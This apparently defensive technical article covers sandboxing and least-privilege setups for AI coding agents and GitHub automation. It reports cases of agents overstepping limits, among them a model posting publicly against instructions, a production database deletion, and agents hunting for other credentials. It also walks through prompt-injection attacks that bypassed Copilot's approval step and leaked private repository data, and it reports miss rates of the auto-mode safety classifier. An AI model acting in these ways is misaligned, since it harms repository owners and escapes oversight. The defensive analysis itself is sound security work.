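The agent can still read some of those secrets. Arrange Act Assert, a software development blog, notes that Docker's sandbox keeps the login for the model on the host but stores logins for image registries, the servers from which others download images, in a file the agent can read. With such a login, an agent could replace an image used in production without leaving the virtual machine. The login should therefore cover only the images the task needs, and allow uploads only if the agent has to publish them.

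The project folder is the other connection to the host. Even from inside a virtual machine, an agent can write a startup file there that the developer's editor later runs on the host. The worms of 2026 wrote such files in repositories they infected. The developer could prevent this by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and reviewing its changes before opening them in an editor, but would no longer see each edit as it happens.

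Builders such as Kaniko and Buildah suit pipelines that only produce images. AkitaOnRails recommends them because the job then needs no socket. The job's credentials are still exposed to a stranger's code, as they were at Amazon. A pipeline that also has to test the finished image can run the tests in a separate job, on a disposable machine that has no credentials for publishing.

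## Limiting an agent on the developer's own machine

An agent started from a developer's shell has all of the shell's access unless something restricts it. Claude Code and Codex can restrict it by sandboxing the commands the agent runs. Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and gives it access to only selected files and connections.

### What each product restricts by default

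Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on, according to Anthropic. Until then, commands run with all of the developer's rights, and only the approval system limits them. Codex's sandbox is on by default. In a version-controlled folder, its recommended mode lets the agent edit the project and run commands there. The table compares the defaults once each sandbox is on.

| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex CLI | Docker Sandboxes |
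|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The whole computer, apart from certain blocked directories | No default limit stated | The project folder, a shared folder of agent skills, and the virtual machine's own files |
| Writing files | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds | The project and temporary folders | The project and the virtual machine |
| Network access | No domains until someone or something approves one | Off | Only domains on an allow list |
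| Environment variables | Commands receive them unless the developer lists them for removal | Not covered in OpenAI's guide to the sandbox | The host's variables stay outside unless the developer passes them in |
| Child processes | Same limits as the command that started them | Same limits as the command that started them | Same virtual machine |
| Can a command read secrets outside the project? | Yes | Apparently yes | No, unless the developer shares them |

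The last row matters most for the cases in earlier sections. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a test can still open the developer's SSH key or stored cloud profile. Anthropic acknowledges this and lets developers list the files and variables to block, but supplies no list of its own. OpenAI says that Codex can, by default, read files and edit within the workspace, so the same key is presumably readable there. A likely reason for both choices is that compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across the disk, so strictly limiting reads would break many tools.

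Docker Sandboxes keeps the home directory out of the agent's reach, but not secrets inside the project. Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that a `.env` file, where many projects keep passwords, stays readable even when the agent works on a private copy of the repository. By default, the sandbox shares the folder where the developer starts it with the agent, so starting it in the home directory would expose all the files that the virtual machine was supposed to protect.

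Claude Code's file-reading and web-fetching tools, its hooks, and local MCP servers run outside its sandbox. If a developer blocks access to their SSH key only in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read the key, but Claude can still open it with the file-reading tool unless a permission rule forbids that too. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or a separate sandbox program, which puts all these parts behind one boundary. In Docker's design, local MCP servers also run on the host with the host's permissions, and Docker advises treating them as trusted.

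### How the limits work

Any process started inside an operating-system sandbox inherits the sandbox's limits, so a library that a test loads can't escape by starting another program.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. The harness starts a command with a profile of permitted operations, and the kernel blocks the rest. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, as ai-jail does, to make most of the disk read-only for the command.

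Linux sandboxes often use two other mechanisms, seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters the requests that a program makes to the kernel. Codex applies it by default. In Claude Code it is an optional package that blocks Unix sockets, and without it, a command may be able to reach the Docker socket. Landlock lets a process give up access to files for itself and its children. OpenAI moved Codex's Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115, and "landlock" now appears in the Codex guide only as another name for a command that tests the sandbox.

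Write limits also have to cover some files inside the project, because those files run automatically later. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands cannot change the agent's own settings, git hooks or VS Code's project settings, so a malicious test could not plant the startup files that the 2026 worms used. Codex protects the repository's `.git` folder and its own settings, but its documented list does not include VS Code's folder. Because Codex protects all of `.git`, the agent cannot make a commit without leaving the sandbox. Docker's default sharing protects none of these files, so Docker tells developers to review them as they would a stranger's pull request.

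Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command's direct access to the internet and routes its connections through a proxy on the developer's machine, which checks the requested domain against the allow list. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check which site a program asks for but not what the program sends. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com permits access to everything on it, including other users' content. An attacker with a GitHub account could use the same permission to receive stolen data. Anthropic adds that a program may be able to misstate its destination and reach a site not on the list. Codex's optional connection filter, described in the previous section, works similarly.

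Docker's virtual machine has its own kernel. To break out, a hostile program would need a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, whereas a flaw in the host's kernel could be enough to escape from bubblewrap.

### What the failing test could still reach

Suppose the failing test from the first section loads a malicious library. The next table shows what the library could reach before anyone approves an exception.

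| Item | Claude Code, sandbox off | Claude Code, sandbox on | Codex CLI | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other projects and documents | Read and change | Read | Apparently read | Nothing |
| SSH key | Read and use | Read | Apparently read | Use through a forwarded connection, but not read |
| Cloud profile | Read and use | Read | Apparently read | Nothing |
| GitHub login | Read and use | Read, if a file or variable contains it | Apparently read, if a file contains it | Use, if the developer has supplied it |
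| Docker | The host's daemon | Normally nothing | Normally nothing | A daemon inside the virtual machine |
| Sending data out | Anywhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | Domains on the allow list |

With either command sandbox, the library can read the SSH key but cannot send it anywhere. The sandbox removes external communication from Willison's trifecta but leaves the agent with access to private data and exposure to untrusted content. However, if the test needs a package and the developer approves the site that hosts it, the library may be able to use that site to send out anything it can read.

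Data can also leave through the agent. If the library prints the key in the test results, the key enters the model's context, and an injected instruction could lead Claude to include it in a web request. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows permission rules, not the sandbox's list of domains. Blocking access to the credential files as well prevents their contents from leaking either way, and fixing a unit test should not require any of them.

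Docker's sandbox takes the opposite approach, exposing little that could be stolen but allowing connections to more sites. Its Balanced network preset already allows package registries and code hosts, so a test can download libraries without interrupting the developer. A downloaded library could use the same sites to publish the project's source code. This hardly matters for a public repository, but a company with secret code should choose the stricter preset and add allowed domains one at a time.

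### How a credential proxy works

Some tasks do need a credential. An agent in a virtual machine has to call its model, and it may have to open a pull request. A credential proxy lets the agent do this without holding the key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the process:

1. The developer stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. The virtual machine receives a placeholder with no value outside it.
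3. A program in the sandbox sends an encrypted web request, which passes through the proxy on the host.
4. The proxy checks that the network policy allows the destination and that the stored key belongs to that service.
5. It writes the real key into the request's authentication header and forwards it.
6. The service's response goes back to the sandbox.

For secrets that developers define themselves, the proxy also hides any copies it finds in the response, because some services repeat a request's headers in error messages. Docker warns that this filter can't recognise every way a service might transform the secret.

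The Nx malware would have found only a placeholder for the key, and an attacker could not have used that placeholder from another machine after the session. An article on DZone sums up this benefit as "You cannot steal what you never had." However, the agent and any other program in the sandbox can still use the key through the proxy.

Let K be the operations that the credential permits, and Q the requests to which the proxy adds it. Through the proxy, the sandbox can carry out

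K ∩ Q,

the operations that are in both sets. Docker's proxy selects requests by their destination and sets the header in which the key belongs. If Q includes every request to the service's domain, K ∩ Q is simply K. A proxy that held PocketOS's hosting token would have hidden it from the agent and still added it to a request to delete the database. To prevent the deletion, somebody would have to make K smaller with a narrower token, or make Q smaller with a proxy that also checks which operation a request asks for.

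SSH keys have the same problem, even though the private key never enters the virtual machine. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs login requests, into the virtual machine, where any process can ask it for a signature. Some newer sandbox configurations have to request this forwarding. If the network policy also permits the connection, a malicious library could log in to the developer's servers or upload code to GitHub. Turning forwarding off prevents this but also disables SSH-based uploads and commit signing, neither of which is needed to fix the failing test.

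Docker has extended the proxy to container registries. According to its current documentation, registry logins stay on the host and the sandbox never stores them on disk. The readable registry login described in the previous section therefore appears to be gone, but an agent can still use the login to upload images if the developer enables it for the sandbox.

Claude Code can do something similar for individual commands, replacing chosen secrets with placeholders that its proxy swaps for the real values. This requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a protected credential file entirely, so tools that log in with the file stop working in the sandbox. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex takes a simpler approach. Secrets are available while a setup script installs dependencies, then are removed before the agent starts. This works for downloading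 a private library that needs a password, but not for a task in which the agent itself has to call a service that requires a secret.

### Approval prompts and stored rules

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, whereas approval only determines whether it starts. If a developer approves running a test outside the sandbox, the test and every library it loads have all the rights of the developer's account, even if the command looked harmless.

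Developers approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show how many approvals were careless, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they give prompts for individual commands much less thought than a proposal for the whole task.

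Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands when prompted, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on code in an artificial environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. People protecting their own production systems might look harder than testers with nothing to lose, but that difference alone does not easily explain the decline during a session.

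Many developers avoid the prompts by storing allow rules, which let matching commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule for the shell by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A rule for Python is almost as broad as one for every command, because a Python program can start any other program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of those may have run in a disposable virtual machine, where switching off the checks is reasonable.

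An allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. A developer who allowed a download tool months ago, to avoid repeated prompts, may therefore have let it bypass the sandbox's file and domain limits. Claude Code has a strict setting that turns off these retries.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse* that a repository's content can influence how broad a permission an agent requests, so the scope of a stored rule may not be entirely the developer's choice.

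### Auto mode and its error rates

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a separate model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. File reads and edits within the project skip this review. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to approve an action, and the tool output so that injected text could not reach it.

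Review happens in two stages. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever it flagged. Anthropic's first results show the trade-off:

| Set of actions | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
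| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying but somewhat less safe. The 17% figure is about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to clean up a pull request does not clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history.

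Auto mode is supposed to stop an agent from searching for other credentials after a login error, a pattern that closely resembles the start of the PocketOS incident. Claude Code also suspends very broad allow rules when it enters auto mode, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

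In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic then made it the default on several subscription plans from 14 August. Anthropic also cites the Trajectory Labs evaluation mentioned earlier, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. That result is weak evidence of the classifier's effect, because attacks on the same generation of models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

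An independent test gave a far worse result. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 system-administration scenarios, and many risky changes went through as file edits that it never reviewed. The scenarios were deliberately unclear about what the user had permitted, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. The result is still relevant because people often give agents vague instructions, and Anthropic's figures show that the classifier has the most trouble judging whether the user consented.

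Auto mode is probably an improvement for anyone who would otherwise approve prompts by reflex or switch them off. It does not reduce the agent's access, so a wrong decision by the classifier exposes whatever the account can reach. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

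### Whether developers keep strict limits switched on

If a sandbox stops developers from working, they may turn it off and lose its protection. Anthropic has described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", and its troubleshooting guide includes examples of the problems. On macOS, uploading code over SSH fails in Claude Code's sandbox, and command-line tools for GitHub and Google Cloud may fail too. On Linux, a test in the sandbox cannot connect directly to a database that the developer is running on the same machine. In several of these cases, the suggested fix is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it has no limits on files or network access.

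The figures on allow rules and disabled checks mainly measure impatience with prompts, so they do not establish how often developers abandon sandboxes. A sandbox can reduce that impatience. In one of Claude Code's modes, sandboxed commands run without approval, so a developer who accepts the boundary is interrupted less often. This trade-off works well for the failing test, which needs one repository and perhaps one package site. It works less well for an agent that uses cloud tools, local databases and containers all day. A virtual machine suits that agent better, provided the services it needs can run there too.

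OpenAI (2026) describes making such compromises within the company. Staff must run Codex in a sandbox and cannot override this requirement. Codex can contact expected sites, has to ask about unfamiliar ones, and stores its login credentials in the system keychain. A reviewing agent handles many requests to leave the sandbox. When an alert goes off, the security team uses Codex's logs to find out what the user had asked for.

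The published settings are looser in two places. They let Codex write to the developer's whole development folder, so an agent fixing a test in one project may be able to change another. They also let certain read-only commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One of these inspects Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. Even reading can be harmful there, because the same command can normally display stored secrets if the developer's account has access to them. Both exceptions prevent many interruptions. OpenAI gives no figures on how often the sandbox blocked useful work or prevented harm, so its account shows that people can work under these limits but not how well the limits protect them.

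Smaller teams may have nobody to choose such settings. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them code with an AI assistant. Some had started restricting their agents' permissions without formal guidance from their employers or support from their tools. The sample was too small to show how common this is, and some participants were recruited through personal contacts. The finding fits the products' defaults, since a Claude Code user has to know that the sandbox exists and then separately decide which credentials to hide from it.

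Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox and forbid retries outside it. Claude Code then cannot start directly on Windows, where the sandbox does not run. Without such a requirement, a project's own settings file can list commands to run outside the sandbox, which gives whoever wrote that file some influence over the developer's protection, as in the Amazon Q flaw. Those commands still go through the approval system, but a stored rule may allow them.

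When a tool fails in the sandbox, Anthropic recommends first allowing the one extra folder or site it needs. For example, if a build tool writes to a folder outside the project, the developer can add that folder and keep every other limit. Excluding the tool from the sandbox is quicker, but it gives the tool full access to the developer's account again. That access includes the SSH key, which the sandbox did not hide either.

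## Letting an agent propose repository changes without letting it publish them

A sandbox limits what an agent does on the machine where it runs, but not what happens to a change once the agent has pushed it to GitHub. Most teams want the agent to suggest changes and a person to decide which ones reach users. GitHub's permissions do not separate suggesting a change from publishing it, so teams must use branch rules, a separate account for the agent, or a program that writes to the repository on the agent's behalf.

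### What write access includes

An agent with write access to a repository may be able to comment, label issues, push a branch, edit workflow files, approve a pull request, merge it, or publish a release. With administrator rights it can also change the repository's settings. A maintainer can correct a wrong label in seconds, while a bad release may reach thousands of machines first. GitHub groups these rights as follows:

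| Permission | Rights it includes |
|---|---|
| `issues: write` | Comment on, label, edit and close issues |
| `pull-requests: write` | Open, label, comment on and approve pull requests |
| `contents: write` | Push branches, merge pull requests, move tags and publish releases |
| `workflows: write` | Edit workflow files, in combination with `contents: write` |
| `administration: write` | Change settings, including the rules that protect branches |

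An agent usually proposes a code change by pushing a branch and opening a pull request, which requires `contents: write` and `pull-requests: write`. The same two permissions let it approve and merge somebody else's pull request and publish the result. GitHub has no permission that allows pushing a branch but not merging.

An agent that works in a fork doesn't need `contents: write` on the original repository, and its pull requests are subject to the limits GitHub normally places on those from outside contributors. This separates proposing from publishing very well, but tests that need a secret will fail, and companies may forbid forks of private code.

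### Which token the agent holds

The type of token determines how many repositories these permissions cover, how long they last and whose name appears on the agent's actions.

| Token | Repositories | Permissions | Lifetime | Acts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic personal token | All that the developer can access | Broad scopes such as "repo" | Until it expires or someone revokes it; it may have no expiry date | The developer |
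| Fine-grained personal token | Chosen repositories of one owner | Chosen individually | As above, within any limit the organisation sets | The developer |
| GITHUB_TOKEN | The one that contains the workflow | Set in the workflow file; never workflow files or settings | One job | GitHub Actions |
| Installation token | Those where the App is installed, or fewer on request | The App's permissions, or fewer on request | One hour | The App |

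A fine-grained token is much safer than a classic one, but it still can't allow pushing without also allowing merging. With either kind of personal token, GitHub attributes the agent's actions to the developer. If a colleague opens a pull request, the agent can approve it in the developer's name, and GitHub will count that as a person's approval. An agent that acts as a GitHub App has its own identity, so maintainers can write rules for it.

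Instructing an agent not to publish is a poor substitute for giving it a token with fewer permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had posted to public GitHub against its instructions.

### What branch protection adds

Branch protection lets maintainers set rules for named branches, such as requiring every change to the main branch to arrive in a pull request, pass automatic checks and receive a certain number of approvals. GitHub then refuses a direct push to main, even one made with a token that has `contents: write`. This gives an agent roughly the missing right to propose changes without publishing them, since it can push other branches but needs somebody's approval to merge.

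Some accounts, often including those of administrators, may have permission to bypass the rules. A rule for main does not cover tags, so an agent might still move a tag such as `v1`, which other repositories follow, or publish a release from an unreviewed branch. Maintainers can prevent this with a separate rule for tags.

Pushing to an unprotected branch can also start workflows. GitHub normally reads the workflow file from the commit that triggered the run, so anyone who can edit that file on a branch can run commands with the repository's secrets before any review. An agent that cannot edit workflow files can still change a test that a workflow runs, and code that runs in a build can usually access the build's credentials.

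In June 2026, GitHub (2026) previewed a control that lets administrators list who may trigger workflows and which events may start them. GitHub checks the list before each run. If administrators leave the agent off the list, its pushes should not start any workflows, but then someone else has to start the tests on its changes.

### How GitHub restricts its own Copilot agent

GitHub released a coding agent for its Copilot service in May 2025 and now calls it Copilot cloud agent. A developer assigns it an issue, and it opens a draft pull request with a proposed solution. GitHub documents these limits:

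- Only people with write access can start the agent, and it does not see comments from anyone else.
- It can push to a single branch, either a new one whose name begins with `copilot/` or the branch of the pull request where somebody asked for its help. It cannot run git's push command itself.
- It cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.
- The person who requested a pull request cannot approve it.
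- Workflows do not run on its changes until somebody with write access has reviewed them and clicked a button.
- A firewall restricts its internet access, though administrators can change the firewall's settings or turn it off.

GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but the agent has its own identity. Without the rule about the requester, a developer could have the agent write a change and then approve it, which would satisfy a requirement meant to involve two people. In a repository that requires no approvals, the requester can presumably still merge the agent's work alone.

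GitHub also separates the agent's secrets from those of ordinary workflows. In the original 2025 design, the agent received only secrets that maintainers had put in an environment named `copilot`. Those secrets could still leak despite the firewall, because anyone can read what the agent pushes to a public repository. GitHub scans the agent's changes for credentials, which should catch keys in a familiar format.

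Requiring someone to approve every test run slows the work down. Since March, administrators have been able to let workflows run on the agent's changes without approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). This is reasonable if those workflows have no secrets and only a read-only token. Otherwise, it lets unreviewed code run with whatever credentials the workflows have.

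### How an outsider could avoid the approval button

Two days after the agent's release, Adnan Khan, who later found the flaw in Cline's issue sorter, reported that an outsider could use the agent to steal a repository's secrets. *Copilot or Coconspirator* (adnanthekhan) describes how the attack combined three weaknesses.

An outsider opened a reasonable feature request. After a maintainer assigned it to Copilot, the outsider could change the text before the agent read it, then restore the original so the maintainer never saw the malicious version. The altered text led the agent to add a workflow to its branch. The workflow should not have run until a maintainer clicked the approval button, but that requirement covered only runs that Copilot triggered. The outsider could start the workflow by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch. This exposed the repository's secrets and a GITHUB_TOKEN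 with full write access.

GitHub blocked this trigger within about two days and fixed the timing flaw in July 2025. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken workflows that use the pull_request_target event from the default branch, so a workflow file on an agent's branch can no longer use that event. Khan considers this attack fixed. Khan had also reported a second attack, still undisclosed, which worked when retested on 2 December 2025.

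Khan contrasts Copilot with Dependabot, GitHub's older service for updating libraries. Workflows triggered by Dependabot get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, so someone who triggers one unexpectedly can steal little. For Copilot, GitHub left the workflows with full rights and relied on approval alone, so nothing limited the damage when an outsider found a way around the approval step. Dependabot's restrictions would have been safer, although some tests of Copilot's changes would then have failed because they lacked a secret.

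Khan also objected that GitHub did not offer the approval requirement for other companies' agents. The trigger rules GitHub previewed in June may partly address this, since an administrator can use them to stop another agent from starting workflows.

### Separating the request from the change

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in public preview since 11 June 2026 (GitHub, 2026), gives the agent no write access. Maintainers describe a task in ordinary language and list the permitted operations in the same file. A compiler turns the file into a GitHub Actions workflow that can run Copilot, Claude Code, Codex or Gemini.

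GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains how the agent can still get things done. It submits a structured request, and a separate job with write permission carries the request out. For labelling a new issue, the process looks like this:

1. Somebody opens an issue, which starts the workflow.
2. The agent reads the issue with a read-only token, in a container behind a firewall.
3. It submits a request to add the label "bug" to that issue. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
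4. Another job scans the request for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. After the agent has finished, a job with `issues: write` checks the request against the maintainers' limits and adds the label.

Let T be the operations that the last job's token permits, and S the operations that the maintainers have listed. Through this job, the agent can cause at most

T ∩ S.

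The credential proxy in the previous section had the same form, but it selected requests by destination. Here GitHub selects them by operation, which is much more precise. T includes rewriting the text of every issue in the repository. If S includes only adding labels, the agent can't rewrite anything, even if it tries to after reading a stranger's text.

The agent could still choose the wrong label. A stranger might get it to mark a serious security report as a duplicate, and the maintainers might then ignore it. By default the agent can make up to five labelling requests per run. Maintainers can restrict which labels it may use. They should also limit it to the issue that started the run, the check that Google's example left out.

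Adding a label can start another workflow, as in the flaw CodeAnt found in Claude Code's action. GitHub does not start workflows when a label is added with GITHUB_TOKEN, but maintainers remove this protection if they configure the last job to use a different token.

### How maintainers can loosen the design

In public repositories, Agentic Workflows normally shows the agent only material from owners, members and collaborators. This filter would block most injected instructions, but maintainers have to turn it off to sort issues from strangers, as with the caller check in Claude Code's action.

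The available operations have also grown well beyond labels. Itdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported at the first preview that pull requests from these agents were never merged automatically. *Safe Outputs* now includes an experimental operation that merges a pull request after it passes certain policy checks, and another that approves a waiting workflow run. A maintainer who allows an agent to create pull requests, approve their runs and merge them restores most of the authority the design withheld from the agent, although each request still passes through the separate job.

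Maintainers can also bypass the design by giving the agent's own job write permission or by passing secrets to its tools. GitHub warns that the limits on safe outputs do not apply to such permissions. Because an agent in Agentic Workflows is not always read-only, a reviewer has to check the compiled workflow.

For sensitive operations, maintainers can require a person's approval before the write job starts, using the environment rules described earlier for cloud roles. GitHub enforces the wait outside the workflow, so the agent cannot skip it. Merges and releases are rare enough for approval to be practical, but requiring it for every label would defeat the purpose of automatic sorting.

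### Private repositories and public comments

A read-only agent can still leak what it reads if somebody publishes its output. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs showed this in May 2025 with an attack on GitHub's MCP server. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* used the attack to illustrate the lethal trifecta.

The agent's token covered both the public and the private repositories, so it permitted every operation in the attack. A fine-grained token for the public repository would have stopped the agent from reading the private ones, but the user would have had to switch tokens between projects. GitHub has since added an optional lockdown mode to the server, which hides public content written by people who cannot push to the repository. This helps against issues written by strangers, but a maintainer who wants the agent to summarise those issues can't use it.

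In July 2026 the security company Noma obtained a similar result with Agentic Workflows and called it GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow read issues assigned to it and could read other repositories in the organisation and post a comment. Noma wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and the agent copied a file from a private repository into its public reply. The model had refused a plainer version of the instruction but followed it after a small change in wording.

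GitHub's separation of reading from writing worked as designed here, because posting one comment was a permitted operation. The write job can check the type and number of requests, but it is much harder to check whether text came from a private file. A secret scanner may miss text copied from a private README because it contains no key the scanner would recognise.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* says the flaw has no code fix, which is true only of the model's tendency to follow injected instructions. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts more weight on the workflow's excessive permissions, which seems a better explanation. An agentic workflow needs an additional personal token to read other private repositories, so someone had to supply one. Noma tested only its own repositories, so the demonstration does not show how many organisations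 have a similar setup.

Noma asked GitHub to warn users about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web published its article. Maintainers can now restrict the agent's GitHub tools to the current repository or to public ones. By default, according to GitHub, the tools can reach every repository that the token can access. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* says this filter can only narrow the token's access. Narrowing the token's own permissions as well is therefore safer, because they still limit the agent if somebody misconfigures the filter.

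### When the reviewer does not read

Required review protects a repository only if reviewers understand what they approve. Khan predicted that developers would tire of approving Copilot's workflow runs and write a program to do it for them, perhaps with a superficial check by a language model. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that this worry is realistic, though a pull request gives a reviewer more time and context than a permission prompt does.

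Agents also produce more code to review. In a November 2026 post reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), GitHub acknowledges that people cannot read every line of it and presents AI reviewers as the answer. Since September, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code review approvals count towards the required number, though this is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). GitHub mentions no exception for pull requests written by Copilot's own coding agent, so a rule that requires one approval may no longer guarantee that a second person has read the change.

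GitHub's argument for combining several AI reviewers is that if each one finds a particular bug with probability p, and their results are independent, at least one of n reviewers finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of finding a bug, two reviewers would find it 84% of the time, three 94%, and eight 99.9%. GitHub estimates that its most thorough setting, which uses eight reviewers, finds only 67% of real issues, and that its cheapest, which uses four, finds 57%. Some bugs are difficult for every model, and the step that combines the reviews can discard correct findings.

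These estimates cover ordinary mistakes. An attacker who hides a flaw or writes instructions to the reviewer may mislead all eight in the same way. The GitInject attacks on automatic reviewers worked often enough to make this a real concern.

Copilot's review is still useful alongside a person's, and it may catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, so they could accept its approval for documentation and require a person's for workflow files, build scripts and agent settings. People would then have fewer changes to read but would still review the ones that can expose the repository's credentials.

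## Experiments in fitting an agent's permissions to each task

Least privilege requires someone to know which permissions a task needs before it starts. Maintainers can list them for an agent that labels issues. But an agent repairing a failed build discovers its steps as it works, and may learn only from an error message that it has to download a newer library. The task stops if the agent's permissions are too narrow, and if the developer widens them to avoid further stops, the agent again has more access than it needs.

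Models do not reliably limit themselves to the least powerful tool a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

### Four operations out of twenty

As before, let N be the set of operations a task needs, and let G be the set the agent receives. The excess operations are G \ N, and any missing operations are N \ G.

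In an illustrative example with invented numbers, an agent's tools offer 20 operations, and repairing the build takes four: reading the code, editing it, running the tests and downloading a library. The agent must stop and wait for permission once for each of these four that it has not been granted.

| Arrangement | Operations granted | Unneeded operations | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed broad grant | 20 | 16 | 0 |
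| Fixed tier for editing and testing | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Higher fixed tier that includes downloads | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Per-task grant, correct forecast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Per-task grant, one wrong guess | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the developer expected the agent to need the issue tracker and did not foresee the download. One interruption hardly matters if the developer is at the keyboard, but it can stop an overnight job until morning. The counts also don't measure how dangerous each unneeded operation is.

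### Fixed tiers assigned before the agent runs

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a program that manages the configuration of harnesses such as Claude Code and Cursor. An organisation writes one definition for each kind of agent, and the program translates it into the formats of seven coding tools. Each definition belongs to one of five tiers.

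| Tier | Intended work | File access | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readonly | Exploring and reviewing | Reading and searching | No |
| Scribe | Documentation and scanning | Reading, and writing in declared folders | No |
| Operations | Git, pipelines and deployment | Reading and editing | Yes |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | Reading and editing | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Coordinating other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

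Rel(AI)Build will not install a readonly agent definition that lists a shell among its tools. Ordinary code makes this check, so nothing the agent reads later can raise its permission tier. Part of the design still depends on the model following its prompt, which forbids the git agent from making certain configuration changes. A list of blocked commands also covers several of these changes.

Madatha tested the program on 237 definitions, and it translated all of them correctly into the seven formats. It also rejected every deliberate violation: 15 definitions with forbidden tools, 10 altered files and 20 dangerous commands or file paths. Madatha stresses that these inputs were built to be caught, so the results don't show how effective the program is in the field. The paper doesn't compare how many tasks agents finish with and without the tiers. In a single demonstration, an agent built a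 program with 26 requirements, and a later audit found that it met all of them after somebody added a missing test record. Madatha does not present this as evidence that the system helps.

The tiers are coarse on shell access, where a coding agent most needs limits. An agent has to run commands to repair a failing test, so it needs one of the three tiers with a shell. Without a sandbox, its commands can read the developer's SSH key regardless of the tier's file permissions.

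Whether a definition's tool list restricts an agent also depends on the harness. Claude Code rejects tools that the definition does not list. According to Madatha, Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce such a list, although Codex separately sandboxes its commands.

Even so, declaring a tier would be new to most projects. Madatha searched 10,008 public repositories and found permission limits in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%, compared with 33% of GitHub workflow files. Madatha calls the 0.5% figure indicative because the search program often misread the files. Developers may also keep limits in personal settings that a search of public repositories would miss.

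### Permissions that grow and shrink during a task

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent permanently holds a small set of rights, the baseline, and borrows others when it needs them. The agent's owner sets the baseline and an outer limit, the envelope. The organisation's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids dangerous operations and combinations altogether. A program called the credential issuer then handles each request:

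1. The agent asks for a kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a particular repository.
2. The issuer refuses if the request goes beyond the envelope or the ceiling.
3. Otherwise, it calculates what the right would cost and compares this with the agent's budget, which refills over time.
4. If the budget is large enough, the issuer supplies a short-lived credential. If not, it asks the owner.
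5. The right ends when its time runs out, the agent gives it back, or the budget reaches zero.

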